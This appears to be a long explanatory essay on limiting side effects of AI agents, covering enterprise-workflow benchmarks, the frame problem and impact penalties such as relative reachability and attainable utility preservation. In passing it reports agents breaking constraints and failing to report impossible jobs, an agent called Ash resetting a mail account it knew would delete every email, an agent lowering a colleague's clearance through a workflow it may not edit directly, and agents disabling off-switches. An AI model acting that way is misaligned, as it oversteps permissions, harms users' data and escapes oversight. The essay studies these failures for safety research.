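| Model | Goal reached, tool responses | Safe, tool responses | Goal reached, audit logs | Safe, audit logs |
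|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Each of the 50 jobs accounts for 2% of the total. Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 jobs without the logs but broke a constraint in 14 of them. With the logs, it reached the goal in 29 and again broke a constraint in 14, so the number of successes without a violation rose from 2 to 15. The jobs were five variants each of ten templates, so small differences between models are unreliable. Experts designed the jobs to trigger the workflows, so failures are probably much rarer in ordinary office work.

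The logs helped even more with finding violations after the fact. GPT-5.1 identified the broken constraint and the action responsible in 4% of the recorded runs when it had only tool responses, and in 42% when it had the logs. But a log arrives only after the change, so the agent can learn that the clearance has dropped before assigning E, but not before assigning D. The agents also lost track of people and assets as the logs grew. No model recognized that some of the jobs were impossible under the constraints, although the models were instructed to report such cases.

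The models also did badly at predicting the changes. Gupta and colleagues scored each prediction by dividing the number of changes in both the predicted and actual lists by the number in either. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 each averaged 22%. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 tended to list far too few changes.

In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a single update to an incident, the record of an IT fault, produced 88 entries in the audit log, 78 of them newly created and 10 modified. The entries were spread over four tables, which hold performance measurements and the support team's deadlines as well as the incident itself. Gupta and colleagues leave out the platform's internal tables, where some actions cause hundreds of further changes.

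### Reading the rules or inferring them

Agents do better when they can read the rules. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow and Mila, May 2026) used the same scoring on new tests with invented database tables. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 38% and 42% when the prompt included the relevant business rules, and 10% or 11% when it didn't. Training three smaller models on records of past changes raised their scores by less than three percentage points when they were tested without the rules.

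Nair and colleagues also repeated the prediction tasks from World of Workflows, and Opus 4.6 scored highest at 41%. Their setup accounts for some of the improvement over the original results, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% in it and 22% in the original. The original prompts did not include the rules, so the models may have relied on what they remembered about ServiceNow's standard tables, which the invented tables prevent.

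The rules are often hidden only because nobody has shown them to the agent. ServiceNow stores them as records that a program can inspect. But each company has its own rules, and administrators keep changing them, so what an agent has learned may be wrong at another company or out of date at the same one. Some effects also depend on the order in which the platform runs the rules, which can only partly be determined from the records. Even with the rules in the prompt, a score of 42% is low. Today's models would probably do better, but a model that can read a rule may still fail to work out how it interacts with others.

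An agent that can't read the rules can try to infer them. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from October that looks for unexplained changes in earlier runs, such as a flag on an article changing from false to true. The system guesses which action caused the change, then tests the guess in a fresh copy of the environment. It records the rules that pass in a ledger, which the agent consults to keep track of the state. A separate program checks each proposed action against the company's policies before the action runs.

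This raised the safe completion rate on World of Workflows by 5 to 15 percentage points over the strongest competing method, for each of four models. Gao and colleagues stress that the policy check depends on accurate information about the state. In the clearance example, a check that still lists the user at level 3 would approve asset E. The search for hidden rules also concentrates on facts that could change the outcome of a policy check, so the system is unlikely to discover a hidden rule that deletes Ben's notes if no policy mentions notes.

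### Bounding writes or bounding consequences

Since other people's rules cause so many changes, whoever writes a bound has to decide whether it covers them. A bound on the agent's own writes requires

W(a) ⊆ M,

where W(a) is the set of fluents that the agent's calls write directly and M is, as before, the set that may change. An authorization set works like this. A bound on consequences instead requires every fluent outside M to have its old value once all the automatic rules have run.

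Under the bound on writes, the agent may cancel the 12 May event even though the server then releases the room and notifies the guests. But this bound also lets an agent use a rule to make changes it isn't permitted to make directly. For example, an agent without permission to edit clearance levels can lower a colleague's clearance by assigning them a fourth asset, which triggers the rule.

The bound on consequences rules this out, but it also rules out much ordinary work. Anyone who wants an incident updated would first have to permit 88 changes, most of which they have never heard of. A more practical version protects a short list of outcomes. Gupta and colleagues used ten constraints, one of which was that nobody may have more than three active incidents. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of 50 long tasks based on the work of a payments company, likewise has separate criteria for reaching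 the goal and for protecting other things along the way.

The bound on writes is easy to check, because a filter that knows what each tool writes can compare each call with the list before the call runs. Checking consequences in advance requires all the rules and a reliable way to combine them, which the models in these tests did not have. Checking them afterwards requires audit logs, which often need special access. In World of Workflows, giving Sonnet 4.5 the logs raised the cost of a task from $1.79 to $3.60. Someone also has to separate the consequences of the agent's action from changes that other people made in the meantime, and decide where those consequences end. Thielscher suggests that a single step should cover everything that happens until someone has a chance to intervene. By that standard, the consequences of the cancellation include a rule in Ben's mail program freeing his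 afternoon, but not his decision to go home early.

The choice of bound also affects who is responsible for the damage. Under a bound on writes, the agent's operator is responsible for the cancellation and the calendar's administrator for the notices. This is fair if the administrator wanted every cancellation to produce a notice. It is harder to defend in the clearance example, where each workflow did what its author intended and the violation came from two assignments in a row. The administrator didn't choose those assignments, and the agent couldn't see the workflows, but the operator could have asked for access to the rules or the logs before deploying the agent. An operator who could have arranged that access but didn't should bear most of the responsibility for a foreseeable cascade, even if every write was on the permitted list.

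## Which properties count, and how an agent could know it has missed none

The agents in the ServiceNow tests broke constraints partly because they could not see the platform's rules. An agent that could read every rule would still need somebody to choose which fluents to protect, and it would still have to find the consequences that matter before it had to act. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, raised doubts about both in the 1980s. He argued that "most things stay the same" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses which properties to count. He also asked how an agent could know that it had thought long enough about what its action would affect. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other.

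### Fridgeons

People usually defend the law of inertia by saying that most actions leave most properties of things unchanged. Painting a chair, for example, changes its color and little else in the room. Some actions, such as setting off a bomb, change most properties of everything nearby, but that only means the rule has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1987 essay in which Fodor raised a deeper objection to the words "most properties".

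He invented a property to make the point. A particle is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of inertia is reasonable because most actions leave most properties unchanged.
2. The share of properties that an action changes depends on which properties are on the list.
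3. On some lists, an everyday action changes almost everything.
4. No principle makes the everyday list better than one that includes fridgeons.

If all four are right, anyone who relies on inertia is relying on a choice of properties that they can't justify.

The same trick works on the calendar. Suppose the company has 5,000 employees, and call an employee "mayish" exactly when the 12 May meeting is on. Adding a fluent `mayish(e)` for each employee expands the state vocabulary from 19 fluents to 5,019. Cancelling the meeting now changes 5,001 fluents instead of 1, and the strict bound forbids all but one of those changes, even though the calendar and the cancellation are the same.

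Murray Shanahan replied in a 1997 book that the effect on fridgeons is easy to write down. One formula covers every particle:

fridgeon(x, s) ≡ particle(x) ∧ on(fridge, s).

The corresponding formula for the calendar is mayish(e, s) ≡ ¬cancelled(12 May, s). This weakens step 1. A reasoner with successor state axioms doesn't need most things to stay the same, because the axioms specify what changes each fluent, however many change. So fridgeons don't prevent the reasoner from describing an action's effects.

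Fridgeons are still an obstacle to a bound. With the formula for `mayish`, the agent can prove in one line that cancelling 12 May changes 5,000 protected fluents, and it must then refuse the task. The agent can use Shanahan's formula to work out what happens to the fluents on the list, but not whether they belong there. Shanahan, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, accepts that Fodor's point is about metaphysics and that logic doesn't settle it. Fridgeons clearly have to be left off the list, but it isn't clear on what principle.

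One could leave out any property defined in terms of others, much as Lifschitz exempted the lamp from inertia and kept its two switches. The result depends on which properties one starts with, because definitions can run in either direction. As long as there is at least one particle, the fridge is on exactly when some particle is a fridgeon. Someone who started with fridgeons could therefore define "the fridge is on" in terms of them and leave that out instead.

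Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in predictions in 1954. He invented the property "grue", which is true only of green things before a certain time t and only of blue things after t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, but an emerald can stay grue after t only by turning blue. Whether "grue" or "green" needs a date in its definition depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", "grue" needs one. If we start with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which is true of blue things before t and green things after, then "green" needs one, because a green thing is grue before t and bleen afterwards.

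A property like grue is worse for a bound than fridgeons, which add unwanted changes to the count, because it can reverse what counts as leaving something alone. Let `roog(d)` be the number of the meeting's room until noon today, and that number plus one from noon onwards. The 12 May meeting is in room 204, so its roog is 204 this morning. If the agent does nothing, the roog becomes 205 at noon. To keep it at 204, the agent would have to move the meeting to room 203.

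Another way to exclude fridgeons is to say that nothing really happens to the particles. Peter Geach called this a "mere Cambridge change", in which a description starts or stops being true of something without any change in the thing itself. For example, Xanthippe became a widow when her husband Socrates died, and would have even if she had been miles away and heard nothing. We could therefore restrict a bound to intrinsic properties, the ones a thing has regardless of what else exists. This would exclude fridgeons and mayish employees.

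Counting only intrinsic properties also excludes too much, because some relational properties matter, such as being a widow, owning a house, having the only copy of a file, or being free on Tuesday morning. If the agent moves the planning meeting to 11:00, when Ana has a dentist's appointment, neither Ana nor the appointment has changed intrinsically, but she now has a clash. "Ana has a clash" depends on her relation to something else, just as "Ana is mayish" does. The distinction between intrinsic and relational properties is real, but it doesn't separate the changes that matter from those that don't.

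Sperber and Wilson (1996) give the most useful answer to step 4 in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*. Someone who learns that food has been in a fridge can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and can infer more from each of those, but nothing further follows from learning that a particle is a fridgeon. People have a theory of refrigeration and no theory of "fridgeonization", so minds that avoid wasted effort will form the concept of refrigerated food and not that of a fridgeon. Sperber and Wilson admit that a concept can be rich in inferences and still be silly, as in astrology. They answer that cognition serves its biological purpose mainly through theories that are roughly true and give some control over the environment.

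This test keeps "Ana has a clash" on the list, because she will have to miss something, and removes "Ana is mayish". So step 4 is too strong, since there are reasons to prefer the everyday list. But those reasons favor properties that help people predict and control things, while a bound needs the properties people care about. A scratch on a wall has almost no further consequences, but the owner may mind it a great deal. Hardly anyone would object if the agent replaced a web server's temporary files, even though they affect the speed of every page the server delivers.

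### Changes that are real but trivial

Real physical properties can cause a similar problem to fridgeons, which nobody would list by accident. A liter of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a robot arm that sweeps through it pushes many of them aside. If the state vocabulary includes the position of every molecule, and the bound allows only a cup's position to change, the arm can't move without violating the bound. Keeping still doesn't help, because the air moves by itself and the state will change within a second whatever the robot does.

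Taken literally, "change this and nothing else" forbids every action. In software too, even the simplest `cancel(12 May)` will probably add a line to a log, update a "last modified" time and warm a processor slightly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, makes the same point about planners that use the STRIPS assumption, quoting the ecologist Garrett Hardin's remark that "you don't do just one thing". If Dennett tells such a planner only that he is carrying a plate to the table, it will conclude that the turkey on the plate is still in the kitchen.

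One remedy is to describe the world more coarsely. If the vocabulary includes the room's temperature only to the nearest degree and has no fluents for molecules, the arm can move without changing anything on the list. Somebody must decide how coarse the description should be, and the right choice depends on the surroundings. The draft from the arm is harmless in a kitchen but could spoil a measurement on a laboratory balance that weighs to a tenth of a milligram.

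The strict bound on the calendar is workable only because its 19 fluents leave out the log, the clock and the processor. They also leave out Ben's notes, so the agent could delete the notes without breaking the bound. A vocabulary has to omit nearly everything, so the aim has to be a list whose omissions nobody will regret, rather than a list of every change. No formula can certify that a list meets this aim.

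### Three robots and a bomb

Even with a good vocabulary, the agent still has to work out what its action would do to the fluents in it. Dennett explains the difficulty with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too, and although R1 knows this, it has not realized that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

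Its designers conclude that a robot must also deduce the side effects of its plans. They build R1D1, the "robot-deducer", and put it in the same situation. R1D1 considers pulling out the wagon and starts working through the implications. The bomb explodes when R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls and has begun to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels.

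The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to identify irrelevant implications and ignore them. They find it sitting outside the room. When they shout at it to do something, it replies that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications". It is still adding each irrelevant one it finds to a list of things to ignore when the bomb goes off again.

R1 failed through a ramification. Its description of the action mentioned the battery but not the bomb, which moved because it was on the same wagon. Unlike the agents on ServiceNow, R1 had the facts it needed to predict this. R1D1 would eventually have deduced that the bomb would move, but an endless number of conclusions follow from any set of facts, and it had no reason to consider the bomb first.

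More rules about what is relevant would not have helped R2D1, because it reasons by deduction. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who points out that ordinary logic is monotonic, so axioms about relevance leave all the useless theorems in place and add more theorems about how irrelevant they are. R2D1 needs to ignore most of what it knows without first checking whether each item can be ignored.

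Better knowledge would not have saved R1D1 either. Dennett imagines that it knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.5 that the door will open inwards, 0.999996 that there are no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the last number among the others in time. Dennett concludes that the frame problem differs from the problem of induction, which is how experience can justify beliefs about what hasn't been observed. Even an agent with all the right beliefs would need a way to recall the relevant one when it is needed. James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is just a case of the problem of induction, since both concern which inferences about the future are justified. But Fetzer's view doesn't explain what R1D1 still lacks once it has the probabilities.

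### Fodor on relevance

Fodor thought that this difficulty goes to the heart of how minds work. His argument also has four steps:

1. An agent may assume that the rest of the world is unchanged only after it has revised every belief that its action bears on.
2. Any belief might turn out to bear on any action.
3. An agent that knows as much as a person can't go through all its beliefs each time it acts.
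4. It can't pick out the relevant beliefs in advance either, because what is relevant depends on the context.

He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". An agent must stop thinking to act, but if it stops too early, it may have missed the bomb.

The second step rests on a comparison with science. *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (Dietrich and Fields, 1995) explains that Fodor held that people form beliefs much as scientists confirm hypotheses. Evidence for a hypothesis can come from any field, so that "our botany constrains our astronomy", a property he called isotropy. He added that how far we should accept one belief depends on all our other beliefs. For example, whether cancelling the planning meeting matters might depend on whether Ben has bought a nonrefundable train ticket, or whether a fire inspector is counting on someone being in room 204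 to open the door.

Some replies to Fodor argue that he was discussing a different problem. Patrick Hayes, who had named the frame problem with John McCarthy, retorted that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Hayes saw it as a problem about representation, about what somebody should write down so that a program can tell what an action changes. Drew McDermott similarly subtitled an essay "Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". On this view, programmers solved the representation problem, and Fodor gave its name to a much larger question about rationality.

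They were right about the name, but the larger question remains. Dietrich and Fields point out that the frame problem can be seen from outside, as the designer's problem of finding the right rules, or from inside, as the agent's problem of keeping its beliefs up to date as it acts. The designer has a problem only because the agent does. According to Dennett, Hayes himself called the broad version "the whole pudding".

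McDermott also had an answer to step 3. An agent needn't go through all its beliefs if it uses the sleeping dog strategy and leaves alone whatever the action isn't known to change. This is fast, but it ignores just the kind of change that counts as a side effect. A robot that takes a teacup out of the cupboard, for example, will wrongly believe that the spoon resting in the cup is still in the cupboard.

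Searching a huge store of information isn't slow either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. A robot could have an equally good index of its own knowledge. The hard part would be knowing that it should look up bananas and mandolins, so this reply answers step 3 but not step 4.

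Step 1 is the easiest to reject. People don't revise every belief that their actions bear on, as beginners at chess discover. Under Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, a rational agent reasons as well as its limited time and memory permit, so missing some consequences doesn't make it irrational. Fodor replied that choosing where to limit thinking again requires knowing what is relevant. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that limiting how long an agent thinks is different from limiting what it may think about. A robot with one minute to think can use it to consider any of its beliefs. That is true, but the robot still needs some way to decide which to consider first.

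Sperber and Wilson imagine a cook who decides to make osso bucco for Granny because Granny likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specializes in the dish, and is tired of kedgeree. The cook forgets that Granny once complained that good veal is impossible to find. The choice was still reasonable, and nobody would want to review everything they know about Granny before each dinner.

In their theory, information is more relevant the more it changes what a person believes and the less effort it takes to process. The mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice or recall. This works better than chance because evolution and learning have made important things easy to notice. Sudden noises, for example, are easier to notice than constant ones, and faces are easier to notice than feet. The mind drops a line of thought when another looks more productive. It can do all this without calculation,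 by putting more effort into a line of thought while the results are improving and less once they fall off.

This is a plausible account of how people stop thinking. Sperber and Wilson accept that such a mind would drop some lines of thought that had great hidden potential. That is a serious problem when checking for side effects, because an agent that has found nine harmless consequences in a row has good reason to stop, even if the tenth is disastrous.

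Other critics reject step 2. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, objects that science is a poor model for one person's thinking. Scientists work together, keep written records and take months or centuries to change their minds, while a person deciding what to do has seconds or minutes and often no outside help. So even if anything can be relevant in science, there is no reason to expect a single mind to do what science does. Dietrich and Fields go further and argue that no physical system could meet Fodor's standard. The relevance of a fact often becomes clear only afterwards; otherwise we would already know which facts bear on curing AIDS. If they are right, the standard is unreasonable for people and machines alike. But their point about hindsight supports Fodor on step 4, and it gives reason to doubt that an agent could foresee every side effect.

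Fodor later added an argument about the form of thoughts. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to fly there. A classical computer responds only to the form of its symbols, and the symbol for "no wind" has the same form in both plans, so Fodor doubted that computation could explain the difference. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, argue that Fodor's own definitions make one of his premises false. They also treat this problem as different from the problem of relevance, so their reply doesn't help R2D1.

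Hubert Dreyfus and Michael Wheeler accept much of step 4 and blame the way classical AI represents the world. Suppose a programmer writes rules for what is relevant in each context. When a robot takes a cup from the cupboard, the relevant result is having a cup to pour into if it is making tea, or a bare shelf if it is cleaning. To apply the rules, the robot must recognize which context it is in. It can do that only by picking out the relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on a wider context, which it must also recognize. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts". Both draw on Martin Heidegger, who held that skilled people respond directly to a situation that already has meaning for them, without first collecting neutral facts.

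Wheeler sees a promising start in robots that react to their surroundings without a stored model. Dreyfus thought early robots of this kind avoided the frame problem only because they responded to a few fixed features. He preferred a theory of the brain in which past experience shapes a repertoire of responses. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he didn't explain how an agent works out what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation. Some philosophers argue that the problem also arises for neural networks, even though they store no explicit sentences.

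### Whether language models escape

Language models give that last dispute practical importance. A model doesn't store information as a list of sentences, and producing the next word takes about the same computation whether the topic is wagons or elephants. It never has to check facts one by one, so it can mention the bomb without first proving anything about the color of the walls.

Earlier research had shown that a small model built for one task can stand in for a model of the world too large to use, and that people behave as if they reason this way, but it explained little about how a mind finds the right small model. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) proposes that a mind uses patterns learned from language and programs to select what is relevant, then reasons within the small model that results. This answers step 4 directly, because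 learned patterns replace the rules that led to Dreyfus's regress. The approach is probably weakest in unusual cases, because people write a great deal about what usually matters and much less about side effects that nobody expected.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, take the opposite side. They distinguish a "large world", where problems are ill-defined and cues are ambiguous, from the "small world" of an algorithm, where somebody has defined every problem in advance. An organism's goals determine what is relevant to it, and it has goals of its own because it must keep itself alive. An algorithm has only the goals people give it, so nothing is good or bad for it. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that algorithms can't solve the problem of relevance because "they never even encounter it". Their argument covers computation in general, including neural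 networks.

Even if they are right about organisms, that matters less for side-effect bounds than one might expect. An agent that cancels a meeting has to notice what matters to Ana and Ben, but it needn't have anything at stake itself. Even if a model only imitates a sense of relevance, we can test how often it misses something important, such as a bomb.

Tests of whether a language model can handle the frame problem are easy to get wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) restates the problem as a prompt in ordinary language. But whoever writes a prompt about Dennett's wagon, battery and bomb has already picked out the relevant facts, while an agent working in a real mailbox has to do that itself. Dennett's story is also so well known that models have probably read it.

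Tests of predicted effects are more informative. In *ProRAC*, models sometimes changed the state of objects unrelated to an action, which is the frame problem in its original form. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. On ServiceNow, the models' most common mistake was listing far too few changes, which resembles R1's failure more than R1D1's, although those models could not see the rules.

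Language models have thus largely escaped the version of the problem in which a robot thinks until the bomb goes off, but they have no special way of knowing that they have missed nothing. A model that reasons at length before it acts must still stop at some point, which its training and a length limit determine. Noticing the right fact isn't always enough. For example, Ash reset the mail account after writing that doing so would delete every email.

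### Stating a bound and checking it

Fodor's argument about vocabulary applies to every bound, at every stage. Whoever states a bound must choose what counts as a change, and whoever checks it relies on that choice. Comparing the calendar before and after a cancellation will not reveal that Ben's notes were lost if neither record includes them. The choice needn't be arbitrary, since people can give reasons for protecting notes and ignoring mayish employees.

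The argument about relevance matters much less for stating a bound. Someone can write "nothing except the battery may leave the room" without having thought of wagons or bombs. The agent faces Fodor's problem when it must decide, before acting, whether its plan would comply. Under this bound, R1 may not pull the wagon out, so it must carry the battery. If the battery is too heavy to carry, somebody has to permit the wagon to leave, and that permission should not extend to everything on the wagon.

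Checking for changes afterwards doesn't require predicting them. An inspector with a list of what was in the room can find that the battery, the wagon and the bomb are gone without knowing how wagons work. Similarly, a program can compare every file on a computer with an earlier copy, and it will find changes that neither the user nor the agent thought of.

Someone must still decide which of those changes matter, because the comparison will list log entries and temporary files alongside any deleted notes. But the list is finite, since it includes only things that happened. The 88 entries from the single ServiceNow update would take a few minutes to read, whereas R1D1 was working through conclusions that never run out. A comparison misses effects that come later, such as Ben's wasted train journey, and effects on anything that nobody copied.

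The larger drawback is that the damage has already happened when the agent compares states. Dennett suspects that people stay out of trouble less by planning well than by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress often. An agent can also check its progress by comparing states after each step and undoing any step that changed too much. This would protect a room booking, which the agent can restore, but it would not have saved R1, because R1's first step brought the bomb out with it.

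## Measuring change and penalising it

An agent can undo a bad step only if the step is reversible, so it also has to weigh changes while planning. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives a planner two kinds of instruction for this. In one of its examples, which resembles Ash's reset of the mail account, a user tells a software robot to bring disk use below 90%, and the robot does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

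### Constraints on disturbing and restoring

The instruction `dont-disturb(C)` forbids any step that makes the condition C false. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the j-th action. A plan obeys the instruction if, for every way θ of putting particular objects in place of the variables in C,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ for every j.

Here ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the formula on the right. For the disk, C is "file f is on the backup tape or f still exists". The agent needn't repair what was already wrong. For example, if the user wants some files kept private and one was already public, the agent may leave it public.

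Before adding an action to the plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. Deleting `paper.tex` would make C false if the tape has no copy. The planner can also copy the file to tape, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free space. If an unwanted effect happens only under some condition, the planner can also make sure the condition is false. If none of these options works, it refuses the request.

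The weaker instruction `restore(C)` requires only that C be true again when the plan ends. For example, an agent may decompress old mail to search it if it compresses the mail again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni ranked the instructions so that `dont-disturb` overrides the user's request, and the request overrides `restore`. In the calendar, `dont-disturb` would suit notices, because nobody can take them back, and `restore` would suit room bookings.

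Their planner first finds a way to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up. This can fail if the planner picks an action whose mess cannot be cleaned up when another action would have made no mess. They did not run into this in the cases they tried, which they attribute to most actions on a computer or in a kitchen being reversible. They also assumed that the agent knows the whole starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action's description lists all its effects, which excludes ramifications.

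Someone must still write every constraint, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, calls "both labor-intensive and brittle". Some goals also require limited damage. Weld and Etzioni observe that making an omelet means breaking eggs, and the question is how many. Their language offered no good way to settle this, because finding the plan that uses the fewest eggs might require examining every plan.

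### From a list to a number

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests penalizing the robot for change in general, because nobody can list every harmful side effect. The robot could knock over the vase, short out a socket or damage a wall, for example. An impact measure is a number for how much an action changed, used as a penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at time t as

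r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the state at time t, and aₜ is the agent's action. The function d measures how far the new state deviates from the baseline state s′ₜ₊₁, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalised. Walking around the vase takes the robot only a little longer, so even a modest penalty for breaking it makes the detour worthwhile. The reward for making an omelet is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, whereas a constraint against irreversible change would forbid the omelet however large the reward.

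The simplest choice for d is the number of fluents that differ. This treats releasing a room and emailing Ana as equally serious, although only the first is reversible. The count also depends on how the state is described. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that a spinning fan can be described as constant or as constantly changing.

That paper also considers penalizing an agent's control over its surroundings, measured in bits of information. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives only one bit of control, since the agent can either press it or not. An agent penalized for control might also destroy a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

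### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure the options that an action removes. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣ^N],

where π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y under π, and E is the expected value. The discount factor γᵣ is at most 1. If it equals 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. If it is smaller, states that take longer to reach count for less.

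One could set d to 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break 99 more at no extra cost. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

S is the set of states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state s in S. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents newly reachable states from compensating for lost ones.

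Suppose Ana is the only guest on 12 May. Two fluents record whether the meeting has a room and whether Ana has received a notice, so there are four states. At the start, the meeting has a room and Ana has not received a notice. The agent can cancel the meeting with or without sending her a notice, and cancelling releases the room. With γᵣ = 1, the reachabilities are as follows.

| State s | After doing nothing | After cancelling silently | After cancelling with a notice |
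|---|---|---|---|
| room held, Ana not notified | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| room released, Ana not notified | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| room held, Ana notified | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| room released, Ana notified | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent cancels silently, it can still reach all four states, because it can book the room again and can still write to Ana, so the penalty is 0. If it cancels with a notice, it can no longer reach the two states in which she has not heard, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If γᵣ is 0.9, the penalty for cancelling silently is 0.0475, because rebooking the room takes a step, and the penalty for cancelling with a notice is 0.475.

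The measure accounts sensibly for reversibility, but here it favors the worse action. Ana will turn up to a cancelled meeting unless someone tells her. If the task reward is the same either way, any positive β makes the agent cancel silently.

Averaging over states also makes the measure less sensitive to the amount of damage than it appears. With undiscounted reachability and a hundred intact vases, breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking all hundred brings the total to just under 1, so the first vase adds more to the penalty than the other 99 together.

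### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured change by its effect on the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary goals, which are reward functions r₁, …, r_N that need have nothing to do with the task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under r_i if it did a in state s and then pursued r_i as well as possible. A discount factor γ reduces rewards that come later. With ∅ for doing nothing, attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses three formulas:

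penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

λ sets the weight of the penalty, as β does above. Dividing by the scale stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The idea is that a harmful change usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilled paint obstructs every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine obstructs every goal that requires something it could have made. The designer's true goal is probably among those affected, so the agent can protect it by avoiding such changes, without knowing what the goal is.

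In the calendar example, suppose r₁ gives 1 for every step at which the meeting holds a room, and r₂ gives 1 for every step at which Ana has not been notified. The next step's reward counts in full, and rewards shrink by a factor of γ = 0.9 with each step after that. If the agent does nothing, it can still collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under each goal, so the scale is the sum, 20. A silent cancellation loses one step's reward under r₁ before the agent can rebook, and nothing under r₂, so the scaled penalty is 1/20 = 0.05. A cancellation with a notice also loses all 10 under r₂, so its penalty is 11/20 = 0.55.

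If we replace r₂ with a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step at which Ana *has* been notified, doing nothing for a step allows a total reward of 9, and sending the notice now allows 10. The scale becomes 19. The scaled penalty for cancelling with a notice falls by a factor of five, to 2/19, or about 0.11, even though the notice is the same.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, partly to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch beforehand improves its prospects under almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) nonetheless penalizes only losses, on the ground that only harmful changes should count.

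### Choosing the baseline

Both measures need a baseline, and a poor choice can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty at all.

The obvious baseline is the starting state. This works if the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it penalises the agent for what other people do. If Ben asks the calendar to release a room permanently, an agent with this baseline has a reason to block his request. Krakovna and colleagues tested this problem in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, but it also takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi.

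The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo the benefit of its own task. In another test, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

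Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It is penalised once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent schedules a notice to Ana for tomorrow, nothing has happened to her a moment later, and by tomorrow the notice will be part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the agent can simulate two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with itself idle from then on in both, and compare them over time.

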